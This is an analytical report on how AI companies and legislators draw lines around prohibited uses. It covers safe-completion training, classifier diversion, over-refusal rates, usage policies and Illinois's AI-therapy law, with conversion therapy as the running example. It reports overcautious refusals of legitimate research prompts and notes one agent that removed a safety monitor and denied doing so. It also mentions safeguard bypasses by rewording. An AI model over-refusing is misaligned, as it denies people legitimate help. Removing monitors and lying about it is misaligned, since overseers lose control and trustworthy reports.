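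During training, other models graded GPT-5's answers. Each answer got a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward was h × s. A full set of dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as it safely can. When it can't help directly, it can still earn a reward by explaining why and suggesting something else.

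GPT-5 withheld the technical details when given the request that o3 had answered. It pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft questions for suppliers.

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 and o3 on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, using other models to grade the answers. GPT-5's answers were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on requests with an unclear purpose and by 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5 is newer and differs from o3 in many ways, so the training method may not explain the whole improvement.

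The researchers therefore also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. In this comparison, the method improved helpfulness more than safety.

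GPT-5's mistakes also tended to be less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

If an answer would be safe to give to anyone, the company doesn't need to know why someone is asking, so judging the answer avoids a problem that Colorado's licensing boards had. But a licensed fireworks technician and an arsonist who send the same message get the same limited reply, which is frustrating for the technician. Intent also still matters under the policy. If a user says outright that they want to blow up a building, GPT-5 should refuse even general information that it would give to someone else.

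Researchers are still studying how much a model should say when it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safe and informative answers. Its own method does not change which requests a model refuses, but it adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals.

### Sending the request to a weaker model

A company can also make false alarms less disruptive by changing what happens after a classifier flags a request. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as suspected attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities. The system notified users whenever this happened, which was in fewer than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data.

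Users who trigger a false alarm still get an answer, so Anthropic can tolerate more false alarms. It used this leeway to divert most requests about biology and chemistry. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers, calls the safeguards "deliberately conservative".

Anthropic knowingly blocks some harmless requests and calls them a safety margin. According to its announcement *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this margin means that a user who finds a small gap in the safeguards will usually reach only content that was probably harmless anyway. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, according to the same announcement, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

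Two months after the launch, Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards. It rewrote the classifier's list of rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier on new examples produced from that list. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now answer far more questions about symptoms and lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, a weaker model.

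Some of that improvement came from a classifier that was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which moving a threshold could not have achieved. But Anthropic also says it now allows requests it used to block as a precaution. It says the new classifier still generally catches harmful content but gives no rate, so it is impossible to say how much of the 85% came from better classification and how much from a smaller safety margin.

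Anthropic sometimes draws the line at something easier to observe than a user's purpose. Fable 5.1, released in September, is allowed to look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often don't. The company admits that some people have innocent reasons for examining a compiled program, and the rule stops them too. But because the rule doesn't depend on how users describe their work, it is harder to get around by rewording a request.

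Anthropic also makes exceptions for particular users. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released in November, are the same underlying model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, while Fable has strong safeguards in both areas. Vetting gives the company information that no classifier could find in a message. This works for a laboratory with a known address, but not for a parent with a question about bleach, who will not apply.

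### How often models refuse harmless requests

Tests of over-refusal used to rely heavily on lists of harmless questions containing alarming words, and recent models do very well on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Fable 5.1, reports tests of the company's models on harmless requests about sensitive subjects in seven languages, and on harmful requests in the same 16 policy areas. The "model alone" columns show results for the model without extra instructions, and the other columns show results for the version on Claude.ai, which has written safety instructions.

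| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, model alone | Harmful requests handled safely, Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The instructions on Claude.ai created a small trade-off in all four models, improving how they handled harmful requests but also causing them to refuse more harmless ones.

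Fable 5.1 scored lower on harmful requests when tested alone, partly because the grading was strict. It often refused the explicit request but then added related details meant to reduce harm, and the graders counted many of those answers as failures. A model that gives partial help can therefore look less safe than one that only refuses, depending on how much detail the grader accepts.

More importantly, Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers that it uses in its products. Fable 5 alone refused 0.01% of harmless requests, but at launch users also had to get past some very cautious classifiers. Outside testers soon noticed the difference. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%. On another exam, where Opus 4.8 took over the diverted tasks, the overall pass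 rate was 22.0%, compared with 22.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 completed itself. Diversion to a weaker model evidently hurts the user much less than a refusal does.

Material other than the user's own words can also cause a false alarm. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the checks in Opus 5, which Anthropic released later, cover everything the model reads, so a file or a search result can set them off. The article also reports that Opus 5 diverts cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5.

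Refusal rates differ between models, even on the same prompts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of the prompts may have been harmful, so some refusals may have been correct.

Biologists fare much worse. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested leading models on research prompts at several levels of risk, and the models refused 30.2% of them overall. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these, but only 51.9% of the borderline ones. If its refusals were based on risk, it should have refused more of the borderline prompts, so it was probably reacting to something else, perhaps the subject or the vocabulary.

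One remedy is to train on harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a publicly downloadable classifier whose developers wrote rules naming the legitimate contexts to protect, including journalism, victim support and legal discussion. They used these rules to generate harmless examples with much the same topics and vocabulary as the harmful ones but a different intent. For a classifier that detects promotion of conversion therapy, the most useful such examples would come from survivors and reporters.

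## Usage policies and laws that prohibit categories of AI use

Classifiers and refusals apply written policies, so some doubtful cases come from a policy's wording. The usage policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe kinds of conduct, purposes and consequences, and rarely depend on particular words. A user can't get around them just by renaming an activity, but someone still has to decide what each description covers.

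### What the three policies prohibit

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, an automated tracker. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the shortest of the three. The table paraphrases three prohibitions from each and adds an invented case that would be hard to decide.

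| Company | Prohibited use | Kind of rule | A doubtful case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Designing or producing chemical weapons or their precursors | Category | A student asks how factories make a chemical with civilian and military uses |
| Anthropic | Identifying an anonymous person in order to harass them | Aim | A user claims to need the name for a lawsuit |
| Anthropic | Products whose manipulative techniques distort behaviour by impairing decisions | Effect | A shopping app shows a false countdown |
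| OpenAI | Tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence, with no licensed professional involved | Category | An app suggests a thought diary to a user who sleeps badly |
| OpenAI | Using outputs to train models intended to replace OpenAI's | Aim | A firm trains a help-desk model that it might later sell |
| OpenAI | Automating actions that materially affect a person's rights or safety, without human review | Effect | Software moves a nurse to night shifts |
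| Google | Hate speech | Category | A history lesson quotes wartime propaganda |
| Google | Impersonating someone without disclosure, "in order to deceive" | Aim | A parody that some readers believe |
| Google | Unsupervised automated decisions that seriously harm individual rights | Effect | A program ranks tenants, and a landlord always picks the first |

None of these rules defines what it bans by name, though an earlier OpenAI rule came closer. According to the changelog at the end of its policies, OpenAI clarified a ban on "Tweet and Instagram generators" in February 2021. A developer might have tried to avoid that ban by offering a "caption writer". In June 2022 OpenAI reorganised its rules around categories of application, and that October it announced "an outcomes-based approach". The current policy is still a list, but mostly of harms and uses.

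Google's policy relies heavily on the user's aims. The phrase "in order to deceive" appears in four of its five examples of misleading activity, including one about harmful health practices. The health example would be hard to apply to a conversion therapist who sincerely believes in the treatment, because that therapist isn't trying to deceive anyone.

All three companies also prohibit users from bypassing their safeguards. Rewording a prohibited request to get past a filter can therefore be a violation in itself, whereas Colorado's definition of conversion therapy did not make renaming the service an offence. Read strictly, Anthropic's ban on intentionally bypassing its guardrails might cover a parent who rephrases a wrongly blocked question about bleach. Anthropic presumably does not intend this, and under its policy running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

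OpenAI drafted its rule on training other models with particular attention to workarounds. The rule applies whether customers do the work themselves or through someone else, even if they never train the resulting model. It also covers outputs that a customer collected for another purpose and later used for training. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the change as clarifying existing restrictions. Clauses like these block only the workarounds that the drafters anticipated.

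### Where conversion therapy would fit

None of the three policies mentions conversion therapy, although TikTok's and Meta's content rules do. A general category may cover it, depending on what the provider wants from the AI system.

Anthropic prohibits misleading health information and the promotion of deceptive products, and OpenAI prohibits deceit and fraud. Both policies probably cover a conversion therapy provider's request for an advertisement promising to make teenagers heterosexual. Like American consumer fraud law, they would be harder to apply to an advertisement for "sexual wholeness" that promises no particular result.

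A provider that uses a chatbot to conduct conversion therapy sessions could argue that it doesn't violate Anthropic's ban on "discriminatory practices" based on sexual orientation because the clients asked for the service. Anthropic also requires a qualified person to review any recommendation that involves treating a mental health condition before a client receives it. Homosexuality is not a mental health condition, so the provider could use the medical judgement that discredited the therapy to argue that this requirement doesn't apply. Even if it did apply, the reviewer could be a licensed therapist who believes in changing people's orientation.

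When the client is a teenager, OpenAI's rule against endangering anyone under 18 is a better fit, because professional bodies have concluded that conversion therapy is harmful. For adults, the nearest OpenAI category is exploiting "people's vulnerabilities", and whether it applies is much more open to dispute.

All three companies also prohibit illegal uses, so whether a use is prohibited can depend on where it happens. Advertising conversion therapy is a crime in Canada, so using an AI model to write the advertisement there would break the policies. An unlicensed life coach in Colorado may lawfully offer conversion therapy. A policy that relies on local law to define what is prohibited therefore also includes that law's exemptions.

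Anthropic's usage policy allows it to prohibit more than the policy's examples suggest. Each main prohibition has a broad heading followed by a list of examples that starts with "This includes". One heading is "psychologically harmful conduct", which Anthropic could apply to conversion therapy even though none of the examples describes the practice. But a provider who read the policy carefully would not know whether Anthropic would do so.

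### Hart's rule against vehicles

In his 1958 essay *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. His example was a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars.

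More careful drafting changes which cases are doubtful, but some always remain. If the council changes "vehicle" to "motor vehicle", the rule clearly allows ordinary bicycles, but the park keeper now has to decide about electric ones. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart attributed the problem to rule-makers' inability to foresee every combination of facts and to their not having settled what they want in situations they never imagined. A council that banned vehicles to keep the park quiet may never have weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, leaving that choice to whoever decides the case.

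Renaming something does little when a rule clearly covers it. If a park bans vehicles, someone who drives a saloon car into it and calls the car a "personal mobility pod" has still broken the rule. The name may matter more in a doubtful case. The owner of an electric scooter could reasonably call it a "mobility aid", and the park keeper might then compare it with a wheelchair instead of a motorcycle.

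OpenAI's rule on licensed advice works similarly. It clearly covers an app that tells a particular user to double their dose of antidepressants, but not an article explaining how antidepressants work. The thought diary in the table falls between them, because a psychologist might suggest one in a session and a magazine might suggest one to its readers.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied to Hart the same year that even the core of a rule's meaning could be uncertain. He imagined local patriots mounting a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is far from obvious that a rule against vehicles in the park forbids it. Fuller argued that people must know what a rule is for before they can apply it. This is too strong, because a park keeper can turn away a delivery van without thinking about the purpose of parks. But knowing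 a rule's purpose does help with unusual cases, and an AI model that talks to millions of people will encounter many of them.

### From lists to judgment

OpenAI and Anthropic now try to teach their models the purposes behind the rules, mainly in documents about how the models should behave. These documents are separate from the usage policies that bind customers.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a long account of the character and values that the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic also uses the name "constitution" for the lists of permitted and prohibited content that it uses to train classifiers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was moving away from a simple list of principles, such as choosing the least racist response. A spokesperson told the magazine that models need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules".

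*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for generally preferring judgment to rules. The first is that Claude is capable enough to be trusted to use judgment, as an experienced professional would be. The second is that training Claude to follow a narrow rule might change its behavior more broadly. For example, if Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, even when that would not serve the person, Claude might learn to treat protecting itself as more important than helping. Askell and colleagues therefore keep only a few absolute prohibitions and try to explain the reasons for them.

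OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, first published in 2024. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means both respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules.

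OpenAI's Model Spec has a new structure, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. The "red line" principles are the same, and the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users is basically unchanged. In his reading, the Spec still consists of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character.

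The new version does discuss at length how to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. The model, which OpenAI now calls GPT, is not supposed to get around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. For example, if a company tells GPT not to email its customers, GPT should not have another program send the email. This rule is meant to stop the AI model itself from looking for loopholes.

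The main advantage of judgment is that it can handle wording nobody foresaw. Suppose a user asks for a ten-session plan to lead a 15-year-old towards "sexual wholeness". The request contains no obviously prohibited term, and no usage policy mentions conversion therapy. A model trained to think about consequences can still consider what the sessions are meant to achieve and what would happen if the teenager remained gay. It could decline to write a plan for changing the teenager's sexual orientation and still help the user support the teenager.

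The same flexibility makes a model's answers harder to predict. Askell and colleagues accept that relying on judgment somewhat reduces "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". A user who reads "act with care" can't predict which counselling scripts a model will write. Two users may also get different answers to nearly the same request, as happened when OpenAI's o3 model refused one question about fireworks and answered another.

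Compliance is also harder to audit when a rule calls for judgment. Auditors can check a ban on helping with a task by counting how often the model helped, but if the model is supposed to weigh harm against agency, they first have to agree on what it should have done. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios that tries to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. Such tests are most useful when the examples are difficult, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers. In Hart's terms, those examples come from the core of a rule, while a model needs more guidance about the penumbra.

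OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published seven months before the reorganisation, makes a good case for explicit rules. It argues that if "be helpful and safe" were the only rule, the public would have no way to debate which content a model should refuse. Greater intelligence wouldn't solve this, because people disagree about values as well as facts. Specific guidance also makes responses to similar requests more consistent, and it helps when the model can't see a user's full situation, which is most of the time.

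That last limitation matters a great deal for renaming. The person asking for the "sexual wholeness" plan might add that they hold a licence and that the teenager chose the goal. A model can't easily check either statement, and the more weight it gives to context, the more easily a false statement can change its answer. Askell and colleagues recognise this risk, and think firm rules make most sense when mistakes would have very serious consequences, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model.

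Someone who keeps rewording a request for weapon instructions meets all three conditions. If the model reconsiders the request each time it is reworded, it may eventually comply. A firm ban on the whole category gives the user less to argue with, though the model still has to recognise what each request is about. Case-by-case judgment is more useful for harms that nobody listed, where one wrong answer is unlikely to be catastrophic. Conversion therapy is closer to this second kind of harm, because it usually involves a series of sessions and the harm depends on how a person uses the advice.

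The Spec also limits how far a model should interpret its users. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which follows instructions only literally will fail in unforeseen cases. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. GPT is therefore supposed to point out what the user may have overlooked and let them decide. This advice is sensible for an angry email but helps less when the user wants to do something to a third person, such as the teenager, and the model has to rely on its instructions about harm.

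Neither document reliably describes what the models do. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Illinois and AI therapy

Lawmakers have also had to define a category of AI use. On 1 August 2025, Illinois joined the states that restrict AI therapy by law. Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* quotes Mario Treto Jr., head of the state's licensing department, saying that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals", not computer programs.

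The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as services provided "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". Only a licensed professional may provide, advertise or offer such services to the public, and this restriction expressly covers therapy through internet-based AI. The definition depends mainly on the service's purpose, so a company does not escape it by renaming its "AI therapist" a "wellness coach", which is also meant to improve mental health.

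If anything, "improve" is too broad, because read literally it could cover a meditation class or a running club that advertises itself as a cure for stress. The definition of "licensed professional" ends with an exception for physicians, so someone could also read the Act literally as forbidding psychiatrists to offer psychotherapy. The legislature can't have meant that, and a court would presumably look to the Act's purpose, as Fuller recommended.

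The Act also limits how licensed professionals use AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and keeping records, with written consent if it assists with a recorded or transcribed session. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect emotions, produce treatment plans without their approval, or communicate therapeutically with clients. Therapeutic communication includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress.

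That last rule applies only in "a clinical or professional setting". A psychologist in Chicago therefore cannot let a chatbot comfort a client between appointments, but a company with no psychologists may be able to sell the same client a companion chatbot that does this, if it can show that the service is not meant to improve anyone's mental health. Colorado's ban on conversion therapy similarly did not cover life coaches.

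The Act has three exemptions:

- Religious counselling is exempt if clergy or other religious leaders provide it as part of their duties, it is explicitly faith-based, and they do not present it as therapy. A church's chatbot would have trouble qualifying, since software is not a religious leader.
- Peer support is exempt when it comes from "individuals with lived experience" of mental illness or addiction. That also seems to exclude software, however friendly.
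- Self-help and educational materials are exempt if the public can obtain them and they "do not purport" to be therapy.

The self-help exemption in the Illinois Act is the one a company is most likely to gain by relabelling its product. It covers material that does not purport to be therapy, whereas Colorado's 2019 definition used "purports" to extend its ban to anyone who claimed to change a client's orientation. A company can meet the Illinois condition by deleting "therapy" from its website, but it must still show that its product is self-help material. A workbook obviously qualifies. A chatbot that remembers a user's divorce and replies to each message is much more like a counsellor, and the Act doesn't settle whether it qualifies.

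A hypothetical app talks every evening with people who feel low and gives them exercises for negative thoughts. The company tries three descriptions of the app without changing the software. The table gives the most natural reading of each rule.

| Description of the app | Illinois's Act | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An AI therapist for depression" | Prohibited | A qualified person must review each recommendation | Prohibited without a licensed professional; "therapist" may also imply credentials |
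| "A wellness coach for a better mood" | Probably prohibited, unless the app counts as self-help material | Same requirement if the app treats depression | Depends on whether the advice requires a licence |
| "A companion who listens" | Doubtful, because the company can say its aim is company | Same requirement, but harder to notice | Same question, but harder to notice |

Anthropic excludes "wellness content" from its high-risk requirements, but the exclusion covers only work that relates to a high-risk recommendation without providing one. The examples are education about sleep, stress, nutrition and exercise. An app that chooses exercises to treat a particular person's depression falls outside the exclusion, whatever the app is called. Colorado's exemption for "identity exploration" similarly protected only counselling that stayed within its limits.

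OpenAI's rule covers advice that requires a licence, so its scope depends partly on state law. The wellness coach could breach OpenAI's policy in Illinois, which defines therapy broadly, while remaining acceptable in a state with a narrower definition.

"Companion" is a more useful label than "wellness" for a company that wants to avoid the Illinois law, because it suggests a different purpose. Many people want an AI system only for companionship, but the invented app's exercises for negative thoughts are good evidence that it has another purpose. An investigator could compare the app's advertising with its instructions and a sample of its conversations, which is more evidence than a licensing board usually has about what happened in a therapist's office.

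Illinois's licensing department may investigate any suspected violation. After a hearing, it can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act doesn't define what counts as one violation. The maker of a popular app could owe millions of dollars if each conversation counted separately, but a large company could treat the penalty as a small business expense if the whole product counted as one violation.

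The objection that succeeded against Colorado's ban in *Chiles v. Salazar* applies less strongly to the Act, because the Act restricts who may provide therapy without favouring one view of what the client should become. It still restricts a service that consists entirely of words, so a company could try to challenge it on free speech grounds.

Some of Anthropic's other rules apply whether or not a product counts as therapy. For example, every consumer chatbot built on its models must tell users that they are talking to an AI system, either at the start of each chat or in the product's interface. The company behind the invented app would have to make this disclosure under all three descriptions, and anyone could check by opening the app. But the disclosure would not make the app's advice safer.

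## When a reworded practice or request is still the same one

The hypothetical wellness app in Illinois ran the same software under all three names, so only the label changed. Real cases are less clear, so anyone who accuses a provider or user of evasion needs a way to tell whether the conduct is still the same.

### Same acts, same aim, same effect

One can compare a reworded practice or request with the original by what people do, what they are trying to achieve, or what happens as a result. These criteria often give the same answer, but not always.

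Suppose a therapist tells a gay 16-year-old that a distant father caused his attraction to other boys. The therapist has him practise making male friends, hoping this will make him straight, and the boy ends up ashamed of himself. The table compares this therapist with four other invented people.

| Person | Same acts? | Same aim? | Same effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A therapist who sets a lonely boy the same exercises so that he has some company | Mostly | No | No |
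| A hypnotist who tries to make a gay boy straight and leaves him ashamed | No | Yes | Yes |
| A pastor who prays for a gay boy to become straight, which the boy shrugs off | No | Yes | No |
| A teacher whose joke about gay people leaves a gay boy ashamed | No | No | Yes |

Comparing aims gives the most sensible answers in these cases, which helps to explain why Colorado and Canada both define conversion therapy by its aim. A rule about acts would stop the lonely boy's therapist, who is doing no harm, and miss the hypnotist. A rule about effects would miss the pastor and wrongly treat the teacher's joke, which is ordinary cruelty, as conversion therapy.

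But people can describe an aim more or less broadly. The hypnotist could claim to be relieving the boy's distress, and so could a therapist who helps him accept being gay. Both claims may be true. Asking what each would count as success is more revealing. If the boy stopped being distressed and stayed gay, the therapist would be pleased and the hypnotist would not.

Effects still matter, because harm is the main reason for banning the practice. If a therapy with the same aim were harmless, the case for a ban would be much weaker.

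### What the providers say is different

Davidson, Haynes and colleagues (2022) make the providers' case in *An International Declaration on 'Conversion Therapy' and Therapeutic Choice*, written for the International Federation for Therapeutic and Counselling Choice. They reject "aversive, coercive, or shaming treatments", whoever carries them out, and point out that regulated medical professionals, not today's counsellors, gave aversion therapy in the past. They do not support anyone who claims to cure an orientation. In their account, the client chooses the direction of therapy, and a change in attraction is one of several possible goals.

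Davidson and colleagues' best example is a bisexual client. They cite British figures showing that almost a quarter of people who identify as bisexual marry, nearly always someone of the opposite sex. A bisexual woman may want a counsellor's help to stay faithful to her husband. It would be wrong to call this conversion therapy, because the counsellor can help without trying to change her orientation, and would do much the same if she were attracted to another man.

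But the federation defends much more than that. The declaration asserts everyone's right to "reduce or change unfulfilling or undesired sexual feelings or behaviours". It also traces same-sex feelings to formative experiences and likens them to other traits that therapists help people reduce, which is close to the old theory behind reparative therapy. Davidson and colleagues treat SAFE-T as a collective term for talk therapies that are open to change, and say it is not a new approach. Talk therapy is different from electric shocks, but when a client asks to feel less same-sex attraction, the aim is the one that Colorado's 2019 law described.

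Davidson and colleagues also argue that change is more common than critics admit. They cite a six-year US study of young people in which about one in twelve or thirteen of the men attracted only to men reported a change, mostly to exclusive attraction to women. But they acknowledge that the review they rely on describes such changes as naturally occurring. If attraction sometimes shifts on its own, that doesn't show that a therapist can shift it, and it makes clients' reports of success harder to interpret, because some clients would have changed anyway.

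Kaley Chiles makes a narrower claim, that her clients set the goal. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of her complaint, she asks clients what they want before she chooses a method, and does not try to impose her own values. If a client is content to be gay and wants help with family relationships, she helps with those and does not try to persuade the client to change. She works on reducing an attraction only if the client wants that.

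That makes her different from a therapist who tries to turn every gay client straight, but she has the same aim in sessions where the client wants to change. A taxi driver starts the day with no destination, but once a passenger asks for the airport, the driver is trying to get there. The client's choice may be a good reason to permit the therapy, at least for adults, but it is still the same therapy. With a 15-year-old whose parents found the counsellor and pay the bills, it may also be hard to tell whose choice it was.

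In her dissent, Justice Jackson argued that the therapy can do harm even when the therapist only talks, because patients learn that part of them needs fixing and come to see themselves as failures when they can't change it. She cited Mathew Shurka, who had conversion therapy as a child. According to his brief to the Court, his therapists decided that his mother was the source of his orientation and told him to avoid speaking to her. He had barely any contact with her for three years, became more depressed and had suicidal thoughts. Nothing suggests that Chiles has ever given such advice, but Shurka's case is good evidence against the claim that ending the electric shocks also ended the harm.

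### Sexual identity therapy

Sexual identity therapy probably has the best claim to be a different practice from conversion therapy. Warren Throckmorton and Mark Yarhouse, two professors at evangelical colleges, published a framework for it in 2007, for clients whose sexuality conflicts with their beliefs. The therapist first asks why the client has come, and whether the client wants therapy or is responding to outside pressure. Together they work out which values matter most to the client, and the therapist helps the client live by them. For some clients that means celibacy. A therapist whose own values conflict with the client's direction may refer the client to someone else.

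Throckmorton and Yarhouse wrote that their recommendations "are not sexual reorientation therapy protocols in disguise". Their framework was supported by people who otherwise agreed on little, including a keynote speaker at NARTH and Michael Bussee, an outspoken critic of the ex-gay movement. The American Psychological Association's 2009 report, which found little evidence for change efforts, accepted that this kind of approach is ethical and may help some clients.

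A man who is still attracted to men but at peace with a celibate life would count as a success in sexual identity therapy but a failure in reparative therapy. A client in sexual identity therapy can also go back to an earlier step and choose another direction, perhaps by leaving a church and finding a partner.

Conversion therapy includes efforts to suppress an orientation as well as efforts to change it. *The scope and nature of sexual orientation and gender identity*, the protocol for a systematic review, defines the practice broadly enough to cover a counsellor who advises a young person on repressing sexual attraction. Throckmorton and Yarhouse advise clients against sexual behaviour until they are comfortable with their new identity, and note that many find it helpful to avoid social situations that don't support that identity. For a client who has decided not to live as gay, this could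 amount to repression.

*'Conversion Therapy' As Degrading Treatment* quotes a narrower definition that British health bodies agreed on in 2017. The definition covers attempts to change or suppress an orientation or identity, but only if the approach assumes that one is "inherently preferable" to another. A therapist who helps a gay client stay celibate, and would help a heterosexual nun keep her vows in the same way, makes no such assumption. If nearly all of a therapist's gay clients chose celibacy and hardly any of the straight ones did, that would be grounds for suspicion, although their churches' teaching might explain it. Sexual identity therapy therefore differs from conversion therapy in principle, but an individual therapist could still use it as a cover for conversion therapy.

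### The dispute over gender exploratory therapy

Clinicians disagree much more sharply about gender exploratory therapy. *Exploring the gender care experiences and perspectives* describes it as required, in-depth talk therapy over an extended period to uncover factors that may contribute to a person's distress about gender. Its practitioners often see medical transition as a last resort. Proponents argue that it helps clinicians tell gender dysphoria (distress at a mismatch between a person's gender and the sex assigned at birth) from mental illness before any medical steps.

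Florence Ashley's abstract for *Interrogating Gender-Exploratory Therapy* finds "strong conceptual and narrative similarities" between gender-exploratory therapy and conversion practices, and suggests that the therapy may be unethical. *Transporting the Burden of Justification* (Ashley, 2022) gives a fuller ethical argument, starting from the professional consensus that being transgender is not a disorder. Ashley argues that a therapist who searches for the trauma or social influence that made a young person trans treats that identity as suspect, though people generally presume that a cisgender identity is healthy and authentic. Ashley concludes that the practice treats trans people as less than equal, so its proponents have to show that it works far better than the alternatives. Equal results would not be enough, because a clinician with two equally effective treatments should not choose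 the demeaning one. Ashley finds no evidence of better results and therefore considers the practice unethical.

The argument does not depend on whether exploratory therapy is conversion therapy. Ashley calls that a semantic debate and cares only whether a practice violates equality. This avoids the dispute over names but shifts the disagreement to whether looking for causes is demeaning, which the therapy's defenders deny.

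Ashley also doubts that anyone can freely consent to conversion practices, since people who sought them out often attribute the decision to absorbed prejudice or social pressure. A clinician should take that possibility seriously, but if such consent can never be trusted, nothing a client said could count as evidence of a free choice. Exploratory therapists reason similarly when they suspect that social influence is behind a teenager's wish to transition. Ashley would answer that many studies associate affirming care with better mental health, which returns the argument to the quality of the evidence.

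The defenders consider that evidence poor. In *Psychodynamic psychotherapy for gender dysphoria is not conversion therapy*, Sinai and Sim (2024) write that Canada's affirming model rests on low-quality evidence and that other countries now make psychological treatment the first line of care. *Supporting autonomy in young people with gender dysphoria* (2025) presents psychotherapy as one of the few alternatives to medical treatment.

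They also have support from the Cass Review, which the paediatrician Hilary Cass led for England's health service and completed in April 2024. *Cass Review briefing* (2024), from the British campaign group Sex Matters, quotes a passage in which Cass writes that psychological work is intended to explore patients' concerns and relieve their distress, whether or not they go on to medical treatment, and not to change who they think they are. Cass calls it "harmful to equate this approach to conversion therapy", because young people might lose emotional support as a result. Sex Matters argues that the review "totally undermines" the case for a ban on conversion practices for gender identity. The passage doesn't support that conclusion, because a ban that depends on the therapist's aim, like Canada's, would still allow the work Cass describes.

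Cass's description fits a therapist who has no preference about the outcome. It less clearly fits one who treats transition as a last resort. That could reflect a preference about who the patient should be, or only caution about drugs and surgery, like a doctor's caution about back operations. If a young person still identified as trans after a year of therapy, a cautious therapist could be satisfied that the patient had thought it through and offer support, while one who saw the identity as a symptom would keep looking for the cause.

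Without transcripts, critics rely on indirect evidence. Trans Safety Network (2024), which opposes the therapy, reports that the guide for parents from Therapy First, formerly the Gender Exploratory Therapy Association, links only to resources hostile to trans people. It also reports that Therapy First endorses the concept of "rapid onset gender dysphoria", which 62 associations want clinicians to stop using. If accurate, this is a reason to doubt the organisation's neutrality, but it doesn't prove what each member does with patients. The Professional Association for Transgender Health Aotearoa, in New Zealand, goes further and describes exploratory therapy in general as "considered a conversion practice", in a statement quoted in Gay Times' *What is the Cass Review*.

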